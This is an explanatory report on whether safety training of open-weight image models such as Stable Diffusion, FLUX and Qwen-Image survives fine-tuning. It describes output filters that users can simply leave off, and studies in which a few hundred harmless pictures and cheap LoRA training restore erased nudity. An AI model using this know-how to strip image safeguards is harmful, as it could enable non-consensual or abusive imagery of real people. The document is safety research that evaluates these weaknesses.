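# Does the safety training of open image models survive cheap fine-tuning?

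## Open image models, their safety measures and fine-tuning

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine the pictures it produces. Anyone can download, run and change these open-weight models. Stable Diffusion made publishing the weights common from 2022 on, and much of the research on image safety still uses its early versions. Qwen-Image, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a newer family of open-weight models.

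Developers usually try to stop open image models from producing sexual, violent or abusive pictures. One method is safety training, which changes a model's weights so that it no longer produces unwanted content. But anyone who has the weights can continue training them with modest equipment. In October, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a model with 5.6 billion parameters that runs on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The release includes a base version meant for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. Whether safety training survives fine-tuning is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how the models work.

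### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most open image models are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design with three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. An autoencoder compresses pictures into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and expands latents back into pictures. The denoiser, the largest part at 20 billion parameters, works on the latents and predicts how to get from noise to a picture. Stable Diffusion has the same three kinds of parts, but they are smaller and older.

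Training works as follows. The developer takes a captioned picture and encodes it as a latent x₀. The program draws random noise x₁ of the same size and a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

xₜ = t·x₀ + (1 − t)·x₁

At t = 1 the mixture is the clean picture, at t = 0 it is pure noise, and at t = 0.25 it is one quarter picture and three quarters noise. The denoiser receives the mixture, the value of t and the encoded caption h. From these it has to predict x₀ − x₁, the direction that leads from the noise to the picture. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over many pictures, noise samples and values of t:

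L = E ‖v(xₜ, t, h) − (x₀ − x₁)‖²

Here v is the denoiser's prediction. Training adjusts the weights to make L smaller. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, computes the predicted direction, moves a short way along it and repeats. The base version of FLUX 3 Image Klein took 50 steps in Black Forest Labs' published speed tests. Early versions of Stable Diffusion predict the noise instead of the direction, but they are also trained with squared error.

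The training loss rewards only resemblance to the training data and has no term for whether a picture is acceptable, so any restraint has to come from elsewhere. A model trained on captioned nudes learns to draw nudes, and it will learn to draw them again under the same loss if someone supplies the pictures later.

### Where a safeguard can sit

A developer can apply safety measures to the training data, to the weights, through a program that checks pictures, or in a service that runs the model for customers. The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, describes all four. It focuses mainly on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent.

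| Place | Measure for FLUX.2 [dev] | Can a person with the weights leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removal of several categories of sexual images and of known CSAM before training | No, but further training can add new images |
| Weights | Several rounds of safety training against misuse of text prompts and uploaded pictures | No, but further training can change the weights again |
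| Output filter | Separate programs that check prompts and finished pictures | Yes, by not running them |
| Hosted service | Filters on prompts, uploads and outputs, and bans for repeated abuse | Yes, by running the model elsewhere |

The output filter comes in the same download as the model, and the licence requires users to run it or review pictures by hand. But the model works without the filter, so a user who ignores the licence can simply leave it off. Black Forest Labs, the developer, acknowledges in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that people can run open-weight models without appropriate safeguards, sometimes on consumer hardware, and that no one can fully withdraw a model once copies are circulating.

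The remaining protection must come from the training data and the weights. Safety training has a large effect on the unmodified model. Black Forest Labs hired the testing firm Cinder to attack its FLUX.2 models with nearly 4,000 prompts aimed at NCII and CSAM, and human labellers judged the results. Safety training cut the number of vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints of the same models. The company says this evaluation could not directly measure robustness to fine-tuning. It expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power an attacker needs, which is plausible, but the test provides no evidence for it.

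Academic work has concentrated on concept erasure, a form of safety training that suppresses one named concept, such as nudity, in a finished model. According to *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), prompts that used to produce the concept must stop doing so, and the model must behave as before on everything else. These requirements conflict because aggressive suppression damages unrelated pictures, but if the suppression is too cautious, an indirectly worded prompt can still produce the concept.

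Some methods retrain the denoiser so that a prompt naming the concept has roughly the same effect as an empty prompt. Others change the text encoder. Farashah and colleagues pair each prompt that contains the concept with a harmless counterpart, such as the same garden scene with the woman clothed, and train the encoder until a second network can no longer distinguish the two encodings. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and steer the model during image generation. In an open-weight model, this steering has the same weakness as an output filter because the user decides whether to turn it on.

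### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Training an image model from scratch is expensive. The most advanced ones learn from more than five billion captioned pictures, according to *Detecting Dataset Abuse in Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024). Fine-tuning starts from a trained model and needs far less data. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, which still takes a lot of memory for a large model.

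Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheap alternative. A model's layers consist mostly of large tables of numbers, the weight matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and d columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, where r, the rank, is small. In Qwen-Image's denoiser the layers are 3,072 numbers wide, so one square matrix has 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 parameters. At rank 16, A and B have 16 × 3,072 = 49,152 parameters each, or 98,304 together, so the user trains about 1% as many parameters as in full fine-tuning of that matrix. The share is 2r/d in general, or about 2% at rank 32.

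This saving limits BA to altering W in only r independent directions, which in practice is enough for an artistic style or a particular face. *Class-Conditional self-reward mechanism for improved Text-to-Image models* (2024) explains that the original matrix stays unchanged and the new matrices are added to it. Users can therefore keep BA as a small separate file, share it, and load or unload it as they like. A LoRA also doesn't have to delete safety training from W, because it only has to outweigh that training in the sum.

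Fine-tuning an image model can take very little data. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) puts the minimum for a style or subject at 10 to 20 images. The experiments in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) used sets of three to five pictures of a single object or pet, and a set of 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of a manga series. The developer documentation from Black Forest Labs lists a consumer graphics card with 12 GB of memory as sufficient to fine-tune its 4-billion-parameter model.

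Most reasons for fine-tuning open image models are mundane. *Generative Texture Filtering* (2026) adapted a Qwen model to remove surface texture from pictures while keeping their structure, and the first stage of training took about four hours on four consumer graphics cards. Character.ai, a platform where people invent characters and chat with them, announced its own family of image models in *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026), all made by further training Qwen-Image. The company needed characters to stay recognisable across styles, scenes and comic pages, and it found no general-purpose model that did this quickly and cheaply enough. It trained for style transfer, scenes with several characters, camera angles and manga, with a separate model for comic pages. It says it built on open models to get pictures within seconds, at a fraction of the cost, and to control everything from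 the training data to the running service.

A rule against all modification would prohibit this kind of work, so a safeguard for open-weight models has to withstand fine-tuning by ordinary customers as well as hostile ones. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with nudity erased that someone later fine-tunes on classical sculpture or beach photography, with no bad intent. Providers routinely do this kind of harmless fine-tuning, on data without unwanted content. Character.ai's announcement compares its models with rivals on the qualities it trained for, but doesn't compare their safety with that of the original Qwen-Image.

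### Imitating examples and following preferences

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate captioned example images, usually with the same squared-error loss as the original training. Preference fine-tuning instead trains it to produce images that are rated higher by people or by a second model that predicts their preferences.

Qwen-Image went through both stages. In the supervised stage, its developers trained it on pictures chosen to be clear, detailed and realistic. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes a preference stage in which annotators pick the best and worst of several images generated for one prompt from different starting noise. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model on these pairs, improving its predictions for the chosen image relative to the rejected one. The developers followed this with a smaller round of group relative policy optimisation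 (GRPO). GRPO needs a reward model, which scores images and is usually trained on human choices between pairs. The image model produces a group of pictures for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the image model towards those that score above the group's average.

This sequence is now common. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three stages in the same order. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists separate reward models for aesthetics, agreement with the prompt and portrait quality, among others.

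The difference matters for safety because people can check a supervised dataset for nudity, whereas with a reward model the pictures are generated during training, and what the image model learns depends on which ones the reward model scores highly. This can improve safety. The Ovis-Image developers credit their DPO stage with making the model more harmless as well as more faithful to prompts. But it can also weaken safety if the reward model scores unsafe images highly.

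Community fine-tunes, the modified versions that users make and share, seem to be mostly supervised. No direct count supports this, but the indirect evidence is fairly good. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) examined descriptions and technical metadata for 63,288 image LoRAs from a large hosting platform. About 21% came from a training program that records the image dataset, its captions and the trigger words, the terms a user types to call up the new subject or style. Another 45% came from a program that records a single trigger word. Captions and trigger words are used to train a model from examples, whereas preference methods need ranked pairs or a reward model. The subjects of the fine-tunes also suggest supervised training. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that the most frequent tags on Civitai, a popular site for sharing such models, include "celebrity", "game"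 and "cartoon". The natural way to teach a model any of these is with a few example pictures.

### How researchers measure safety

In a typical experiment, researchers generate images from a fixed set of prompts before and after fine-tuning, and count how many a detector flags each time. Comparing the counts shows how much protection the model has lost. The result is often reported as an NSFW ("not safe for work") rate, the share of generated images that the detector marks as sexual or otherwise unsafe. This rate depends on both the prompts and the detector.

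The most widely used prompt set is Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) describes it as containing 4,703 prompts from Lexica, a public collection of what users have typed into image models. A common procedure, followed in *Semantic Surgery* (2025), is to report the total number of images that the detector NudeNet flags across the whole set. Many of the prompts are innocuous, however. When *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) used a language model to keep only the unsafe ones, 229 remained, or 4.9%. A model that produced a nude for every one of those and for none of the others would have an NSFW rate below 5% on the full set. The other prompts still have some use, since innocent wording can also yield an unsafe image. But a low rate on I2P is hard to interpret without the unprotected model's rate for comparison.

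The same model can score worse on harder prompts. Hu and colleagues calculated a removal rate from the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected in pictures made before and after safety training. For Erased Stable Diffusion, a well-known erasure method, the rate was 87% on their filtered I2P prompts but 68% on prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an attack that searches for wording that avoids explicit terms but has a similar encoding. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of five erasure methods, found that they perform poorly even without a deliberate attack when a prompt only implies the erased concept. It also found that researchers have often relied on simple, direct prompts to test these methods.

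*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well eight classifiers detect unsafe images, using about 10,000 hand-labelled pictures. It scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are truly unsafe with the share of unsafe images that the classifier catches; a perfect classifier scores 1. On sexual content, NudeNet scored 0.650 for real pictures and 0.596 for AI-generated ones. The filter that comes with Stable Diffusion scored higher on both, at 0.833 and 0.727 respectively. The human labels are also uncertain, because agreement among the three annotators was only moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

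Detectors err in both directions, especially on art. Qu and colleagues found that detectors often classified AI-generated nudity in an artistic style as safe. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found that three classifiers wrongly flagged works of art and disagreed widely on the same pictures.

Newer combinations do better. Alam and colleagues paired NudeNet with LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model built to judge image safety, and checked the pair against three human annotators on 250 images. For nudity it wrongly flagged 12% of the safe images and missed 10% of the unsafe ones. Even errors of that size distort the results. If p is the true share of nude images, the detector will report, on average,

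0.90·p + 0.12·(1 − p)

A model that never produces nudity would have a measured rate of 12%. One with a true rate of 5% would measure 15.9%, and one with a true rate of 20% would measure 27.6%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the sample was small and covered five categories of harm, and a detector will make fewer false alarms on landscapes than on pictures of people. Differences between two versions of one model are more reliable than the absolute rate of either, because false alarms raise the rates both before and after fine-tuning and largely cancel out in the difference. In this example, a true rise of 15 points would still appear as a rise of 11.7 points.

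That holds only if the detector makes the same mistakes before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change those mistakes, because many fine-tunes are made to alter a model's style. When Qu and colleagues converted a small set of unsafe photographs into oil paintings, NudeNet and two other classifiers generally recognised fewer of them as the painted effect grew stronger. A fine-tune that moves a model towards painting or cartoons could therefore lower its measured NSFW rate even if the content of its pictures stays the same.

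## Experiments with harmless fine-tuning data

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, ran some of the most detailed tests of whether safety training survives fine-tuning on harmless pictures. They mostly used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity erased, and fine-tuned it on between 5 and 848 captioned Pokémon pictures. The pictures show no humans and the captions contain no sexual words, but the fine-tuned models usually produced more nudity than before fine-tuning.

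### Pokémon, Naruto and anime illustrations

The size of the loss depended on whether erasure and the later fine-tuning each changed all the weights or used a LoRA. The table shows three combinations for Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). The NSFW rate here comes from a NudeNet classifier that also flags merely suggestive images. The nudity rate is the share of images in which NudeNet's detector finds exposed body parts.

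| Erasure | Fine-tuning | NSFW rate before | NSFW rate after | Nudity rate before | Nudity rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 9.20% | 13.6% | 1.80% | 2.88% |
| Full | LoRA | 9.20% | 8.92% | 1.80% | 2.28% |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.90% | 20.02% | 0.74% | 5.78% |

Even the worst combination stayed far below the unprotected model's NSFW rate of 73.58%. The model regained about 23% of the unsafe output that erasure had removed when both erasure and fine-tuning used LoRA, and about 7% when both used full training. The small fall in the NSFW rate after full erasure and LoRA fine-tuning means little, because the nudity rate for the same combination rose, and Kim and colleagues warn that their detectors produce many false positives and that small differences aren't significant.

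They repeated the experiment with two sets of pictures that are closer to the erased concept. The first set comes from the manga series Naruto and shows people. The second contains 1,000 fan-made anime illustrations, some of them suggestive but none with nudity. They also added a second erasure method, SDD, which trains the model to treat a prompt for nudity like an empty prompt. The next table gives nudity rates averaged over four prompt sets, two explicit and two indirect. The labels "Full" and "LoRA" apply to both steps.

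| Model | Before fine-tuning | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After anime illustrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, full | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| SDD, full | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |

Fine-tuning weakened the protection more when the pictures were closer to the erased concept. Before fine-tuning, the nudity rate of the fully trained ESD model was 45 percentage points below that of the unprotected model. After both had trained on Pokémon images, the gap was about 29 points, and after the anime illustrations it was 12.5. Most of the protection was gone by then, although the fine-tuning images included no nudes.

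False alarms could explain part of this increase, but most of it must be real. Kim and colleagues found that NudeNet sometimes mistakes balls or fruit for breasts, and cartoons are full of simple round shapes. But training on Pokémon lowered the unprotected model's nudity rate from 56.5% to 47.0%, and the SDD model had a rate of only 1.5% after learning from the same pictures with Modular LoRA, the team's own countermeasure. The detector therefore doesn't flag the cartoon style as such.

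The averages combine very different results for different kinds of prompts. On one set of explicit prompts, the fully trained ESD model's rate rose from 24% to 71% after fine-tuning on the anime illustrations, close to the unprotected model's 77% after the same training. On I2P it rose from 7% to 18%. The most relevant test for a user with no bad intent is ordinary, nonsexual sentences about people. On these, the ESD model's rate rose from 1% to 9%, and that of the LoRA version of SDD rose from 1% to 19%. The unprotected model's rate on the same sentences was 14% before training on the illustrations and 23% after.

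Kim and colleagues also used ESD to erase a broader range of harmful content, then tested the model with prompts designed to produce harmful images. A different classifier flagged 46.9% of the images as inappropriate before fine-tuning and 61.0% to 72.6% afterwards, depending on the fine-tuning pictures. The rate for the unprotected model was 82.0%, so the erasure was weak even before fine-tuning. The team also observed that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on photographs of a particular person's face could lead it to generate nude images of that person. They withheld those results on ethical grounds.

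### How the loss develops during training

Kim and colleagues tested their models repeatedly during fine-tuning, generating 1,000 images each time. The prompts combined the name of a country with the word "body", which often produces nudity in Stable Diffusion. When the models were fine-tuned on only a few pictures, the share of unsafe images rose in the earliest steps, then levelled off or fell as the model began to memorise its training set. With hundreds of pictures, the share kept rising and ended higher.

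The study's most alarming figure, 70% unsafe images from some SDD models, probably comes from the broad classifier. After SDD models had trained on Pokémon images for 5,000 steps, the detector found exposed body parts in only 2% of the images they generated from such prompts, or 5% if they were trained with LoRA. Many of the images counted in the 70% may have been only suggestive, or flagged by mistake.

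The models began generating nudity again before they had learned the cartoon style. Kim and colleagues tracked the share of unsafe images during fine-tuning, along with the similarity between generated images and the training pictures. The unsafe share rose steeply while the style was still changing slowly. A test that adds and subtracts sets of weights led them to suspect that fine-tuning starts by reversing the safety training. The timing comparison used a single prompt, though, and a later experiment with another method found that nudity and the new style appeared together.

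The same study includes a newer model, Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 [dev]. Before fine-tuning, only 3% of its portraits had a signature when the prompt asked for one. After 2,000 steps of LoRA training on Pokémon pictures without signatures, 25% did. After 1,500 steps, explicit prompts produced more nudity, but Kim and colleagues illustrate this with selected examples and give no rate. Signatures are harmless, and Black Forest Labs hadn't published what safety training the model received, so the low initial rate may not have been deliberate. Still, the result shows that a behaviour can become common again in a large modern model without any examples of it in the new data.

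### Pictures related to the erased concept

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) chose pictures close to what the model was supposed to have forgotten. For a model with golf balls erased, they used a language model to list ten related concepts, from golf clubs and tennis balls to piano keyboards. They generated 50 pictures of each, used a classifier to remove any that contained golf balls, and fine-tuned the model on one concept after another. They did the same for artistic styles, celebrities and nudity. All the experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4.

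For nudity, the results were much worse than in the Pokémon experiments. The table shows the share of test images in which a classifier found nudity, which was 95% for the unprotected model.

| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After four related concepts | After ten related concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 72% | 76% | 73% |
| SA | 64% | 88% | 94% |
| ESD | 24% | 76% | 73% |
| MACE | 16% | 68% | 70% |
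| Receler | 0% | 53% | 61% |

Three of the methods had suppressed nudity well, but all three lost most of that protection after fine-tuning on the first four concepts, or about 200 pictures. SPM had hardly suppressed nudity before fine-tuning, so it had little protection to lose.

George and colleagues nevertheless classify MACE and Receler as resistant. They count a concept as having returned only if the classifier finds it in at least 30% of the images and the images match their prompts almost as well as the original model's did. The second condition makes less sense for safety than for testing whether a model can draw golf balls properly again, because a nude image can be harmful even if it matches its prompt badly.

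The same methods held up better on objects. The rate for golf balls rose from 0% to 15% with MACE, from 0% to 4% with Receler, and from 1% to 11% with UCE, which calculates new values for some of the weights directly, without training. It rose from 0% to 54% with ESD. The same MACE procedure failed to keep out nudity, so a good result on a harmless object is weak evidence that a method will block it.

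The percentages are rough because the golf-ball tests used 100 images, which gives a margin of error of up to 10 points either way, and the nudity test used only 20 prompts. A classifier also screened the training pictures, and if it missed some unsafe ones, the training data for the nudity test weren't entirely harmless. But neither problem could easily produce increases of 50 points.

### A small study with human judges

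Automatic detectors are a weak point of these experiments, but *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* avoided them by having people judge the images. The researchers applied UCE to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove unsafe content, then fine-tuned the model on 1,220 Naruto pictures. The judges looked at one image for each of 50 prompts from I2P.

| Judgement | Unprotected | After UCE | UCE, then full fine-tuning | UCE, then LoRA | UCE, then DoRA |
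|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 28 | 36 | 39 | 31 | 42 |
| Unsafe | 10 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Undecided | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Blocked by the output filter | 8 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

DoRA is a variant of LoRA. The number of images judged unsafe rose with every kind of fine-tuning, but the counts are small and the output filter makes them hard to interpret. The filter had replaced seven of the original UCE model's images with black squares, so nobody could judge them. If all seven were unsafe, the model started with nine unsafe images, and full fine-tuning did not increase that number. The number judged safe rose from 36 to 39 after full fine-tuning. Only the LoRA result clearly points to a loss of safety, because images judged unsafe rose from 2 to 11 while those judged safe fell from 36 to 31.

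The researchers ran the same test on FLUX.1 [schnell], a faster version of FLUX.1. UCE reduced the number of unsafe images from 11 to 3 out of 50, and fine-tuning raised it to 7. The filter blocked none of the images, but with so few per model, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. The result is consistent with the larger studies but adds little evidence.

### What the SPQR score measures

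The broadest comparison is SPQR, a benchmark by Alam and colleagues that first appeared in 2025 and was extended in 2026. It tests eleven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and some of them also on Stable Diffusion XL and 3. It applies three kinds of harmless fine-tuning to each model. The "lite" profile trains a LoRA, "moderate" changes only the layers that connect the text to the image, and "standard" changes the whole denoiser. The main dataset contains about 5,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes. Other versions use captions in Arabic, French, Spanish and Hindi, or artistic and medical pictures.

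NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard determine the harm rate h, the percentage of images from harmful prompts that count as unsafe. The change caused by fine-tuning is

Δ = h(after) − h(before)

and the robustness score is

R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ))

If fine-tuning changes nothing, Δ is 0 and R is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so a score above 0.5 means that the model became safer. Alam and colleagues instead treat R as a scale from 0 to 1 on which a high value means that the model stayed safe. The exponential also turns small changes in the harm rate into large changes in R. FMN, an erasure method that redirects the model's attention away from the unwanted concept, scores only 0.149 after full fine-tuning. Solving the formula for Δ gives ln(1/0.149 − 1) = 1.74, so the harm rate rose by less than two percentage points.

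The benchmark doesn't list harm rates after fine-tuning, but readers can calculate them from two of its scores. The safety score S, defined as 1 − h/100, gives the harm rate h before fine-tuning, and R gives the change. This table shows the results for all eleven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with changes in percentage points.

| Erasure method | Harm rate before | R, full fine-tuning | Implied change | R, LoRA | Implied change |
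|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 11.6% | 0.149 | +1.7 | 0.146 | +1.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.6% | 0.159 | +1.7 | 0.087 | +2.4 |
| STEREO | 0.8% | 0.383 | +0.5 | 0.923 | −2.5 (impossible) |
| Scissorhands | 0.4% | 0.477 | +0.1 | 0.960 | −3.2 (impossible) |
| MACE | 0.4% | 0.657 | −0.6 (impossible) | 0.670 | −0.7 (impossible) |
| ESD | 6.4% | 0.684 | −0.8 | 0.950 | −2.9 |
| SPM | 8.0% | 0.684 | −0.8 | 0.571 | −0.3 |
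| EraseDiff | 1.2% | 0.726 | −1.0 | 0.942 | −2.8 (impossible) |
| SalUn | 0.2% | 0.726 | −1.0 (impossible) | 1.000 | at least −7.6 (impossible) |
| UCE | 7.4% | 0.942 | −2.8 | 0.819 | −1.5 |
| RECE | 6.2% | 0.980 | −3.9 | 0.980 | −3.9 |

If the scores are taken literally, full fine-tuning made seven of the eleven methods safer, and no method lost more than 2.4 points in either profile. Across the benchmark's other comparisons of languages, picture types and prompts, the lowest score is 0.011, for AdvUnlearn on the adversarial Ring-A-Bell prompts, which corresponds to a rise of 4.5 points.

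Seven of the 22 changes in the table are impossible, however, because a harm rate of 0.2% can't fall by 7.6 points. Measuring h as a fraction between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem, since R would then always lie between 0.27 and 0.73. The mismatch might not be an error, for instance if S and R come from different prompts. Until someone resolves it, readers can't use the scores to tell how much more harmful a model became, and even the ranking of methods is uncertain.

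"Collapse" is therefore the wrong word for these results. The 2025 version of the benchmark described "a general safety collapse", while the conclusion of the 2026 version describes a silent degradation. Both versions include pictures from models that were safe before fine-tuning and harmful afterwards, including models treated with ESD and RECE. These examples show that such failures happen, but not how often. The raw rates in the other studies support "collapse" in some cases, such as nudity after training on related concepts, and a milder word in others.

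The distortion also affects the overall ranking, which combines R with scores for safety, agreement with the prompt and picture quality. UCE scores 0.940 overall and AdvUnlearn 0.411, a gap due mainly to R. Yet the two models started with similar harm rates, and by the formula one rate fell by 2.8 points while the other rose by 1.7.

The benchmark's measurements of usefulness don't depend on the robustness formula. After fine-tuning, picture quality improved for all eleven methods, and agreement with the prompt improved or stayed the same. Someone who checked only these two things would have no reason to suspect that safety had changed.

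### Why LoRA looks gentle in one study and harmful in another

Alam and colleagues conclude that LoRA fine-tuning does less damage than full fine-tuning for most methods, but in the first experiment by Kim and colleagues, LoRA produced by far the largest loss. Much of this disagreement comes from how the two teams erased concepts. In SPQR, the LoRA is usually added to a model whose ordinary weights were changed by the erasure. The matching case in the Pokémon experiment is full erasure followed by LoRA fine-tuning, and the NSFW rate hardly moved there either. The large loss appeared only when the erasure was itself a LoRA. The closest case in SPQR is SPM, which erases concepts through a small adapter, and it scored slightly worse after LoRA than after full fine-tuning.

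The amount of training differed too. SPQR's LoRA profile passes through the data one to three times, compared with 10 to 20 times for full fine-tuning. With 5,000 pictures and the benchmark's batch size, that is roughly 300 to 900 steps for LoRA and 3,100 to 6,300 for full fine-tuning, so LoRA had less time to undo the safety training. In the Pokémon experiment, Kim and colleagues trained both versions for 5,000 steps and followed common practice by using a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA. The learning rate sets how far the weights move in each step, and in their experience a higher one brings unsafe content back sooner.

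SPQR's evidence that LoRA weakens safety less than full fine-tuning does is also weak. Six of the eleven methods scored higher after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, but for all of these except ESD, the LoRA score is one of the impossible ones in the table. A comparison of LoRA sizes is more convincing because it varies one thing at a time. As the rank increased from 4 to 16, robustness fell for all four methods tested, on three versions of Stable Diffusion. This is expected, since a larger LoRA can change more of the model, but by the formula the differences are only one or two points.

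Kim and colleagues also found that LoRA was only sometimes worse than full fine-tuning. With ESD and the anime illustrations, the nudity rate rose by 28.5 points after full fine-tuning and by 20.8 with LoRA. With SDD and Pokémon, it rose by 10.5 points after full fine-tuning and by 17.6 with LoRA. In the study with human judges, LoRA led to more unsafe images than full fine-tuning, but there the LoRA changed only the text encoder, whereas in SPQR it changed the denoiser. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) points out that common fine-tuning methods update different parts of a model but can all reshape how it represents a concept. Choosing LoRA does not reliably preserve safety training, but the experiments don't show that it is especially dangerous either.

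### Why erasure methods differ

Alam and colleagues attribute the differences to where each method stores its changes. In their view, FMN, AdvUnlearn and SPM depend on narrow, local edits that a little further training can bypass, while ESD, UCE and RECE spread the safety training through the model. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it conflicts with other experiments in which ESD was among the least robust methods. After ESD models were trained on related concepts, nudity reappeared in 73% of test images and golf balls in 54%.

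Kim and colleagues suggest that more aggressive erasure causes nudity to rebound more. SDD suppresses nudity more thoroughly than ESD, and it lost more of that suppression after fine-tuning. But their results for ESD don't fit this pattern. The LoRA version of ESD started with a lower nudity rate than the full version, 4.5% compared with 11.5%, yet its rate rose less, by 12.6 points compared with 15.9 when averaged over the three sets of pictures.

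Some of the variation is simply due to how much protection each method provided before fine-tuning. SPM looks stable in the experiment with related concepts only because it had barely reduced nudity to begin with. EraseDiff had one of the lower harm rates in SPQR before fine-tuning, but it also had by far the worst picture quality, and a model that can barely produce a coherent picture will rarely produce a harmful one. Fine-tuning improved its pictures more than those of any other method. A useful comparison would include only methods that suppress the concept well and leave the model able to produce coherent pictures.

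The erased concept also matters, as the contrast between golf balls and nudity under MACE shows. One possible reason is that generating nudity relies on many of the same features as generating people in general. Training on pictures of clothed people can strengthen those features, whereas few pictures happen to strengthen the features for golf balls. This would also explain why anime illustrations did more damage than Pokémon. It can't be the whole explanation, because Pokémon pictures contain no people and still brought some nudity back.

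### How much training a measurable loss takes

Very little data is enough to weaken safety training. Kim and colleagues saw safety decline in the early steps of fine-tuning even with the smallest sets, which started at five pictures. In the experiment with related concepts, 200 pictures raised the share of nude images from 24% to 76% for ESD and from 16% to 68% for MACE. Training used each picture eight times, for a total of 1,600 presentations, compared with 20,000 in the full Pokémon experiment (5,000 steps of four pictures each).

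The number of fine-tuning steps ranges from hundreds to a few thousand. The study with human judges also tested a single prompt for an unclothed man every 100 steps during DoRA fine-tuning. The edited model had drawn the man clothed before fine-tuning, but by step 800 he was topless. For FLUX.1 [dev], the reported changes appeared after 1,500 to 2,000 steps.

Kim and colleagues report the number of fine-tuning steps and the hardware, but not how long the fine-tuning took. They used a consumer graphics card, the RTX 3090, and, for FLUX.1, a professional card with 48 GB of memory. At an assumed one step per second, 800 steps would take about 13 minutes and 5,000 steps about 83 minutes. FLUX.1 is larger and would run more slowly, but even at five seconds per step, 2,000 steps would take less than three hours.

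## Experiments with preference fine-tuning

The experiments with Pokémon, manga and other harmless pictures all used supervised fine-tuning. The effect of preference fine-tuning on safety depends on which pictures people or reward models rate higher. A popular preference dataset contains sexual prompts and images, and models tuned on it or with a reward model derived from it tend to produce somewhat more sexual content. Developers have also used preference fine-tuning to make models safer. There is much less evidence about how it affects existing safety training.

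### The Diffusion-DPO loss

Preference training of language models traditionally fits a reward model to human choices, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning stage as unstable and compute-intensive, since every update needs newly generated samples. The language model can also learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids these problems by training the language model directly on the human choices. Wallace and colleagues adapted it to image models as Diffusion-DPO.

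DPO assumes that every picture x has a reward r(x) for a given prompt, and that people usually choose the picture with the higher reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, the probability that someone prefers picture x⁺ to picture x⁻ is

P = σ(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a large difference gives a probability close to 0 or 1. Training should raise the reward of the model's pictures, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference. The number β sets the size of the penalty. For the model that strikes this balance best, the reward is

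r(x) = β·log(p(x) / p_ref(x)) + C

Here p(x) is the probability that the trained model generates x, and p_ref(x) is the same probability for the reference model. C depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two pictures for the same prompt. Developers can therefore put this expression into the formula for P and train the model without computing r.

Diffusion models add a difficulty, because p(x) is a sum over all the denoising paths that could lead to x. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains how Diffusion-DPO avoids this sum. It uses an inequality to replace whole paths with single denoising steps, then estimates the probability of each step from the ordinary training error. A small error corresponds to a high probability. For one pair of pictures, the loss is

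D = [e(x⁺) − e_ref(x⁺)] − [e(x⁻) − e_ref(x⁻)]

L = −log σ(−k·D)

The terms have the following meanings:

- e(x⁺) is the model's squared error when it predicts the noise in a noisy copy of the preferred picture, and e_ref(x⁺) is the reference's error on the same copy. Their difference is negative if the model has become better at drawing that picture.
- e(x⁻) and e_ref(x⁻) are the same errors for the rejected picture.
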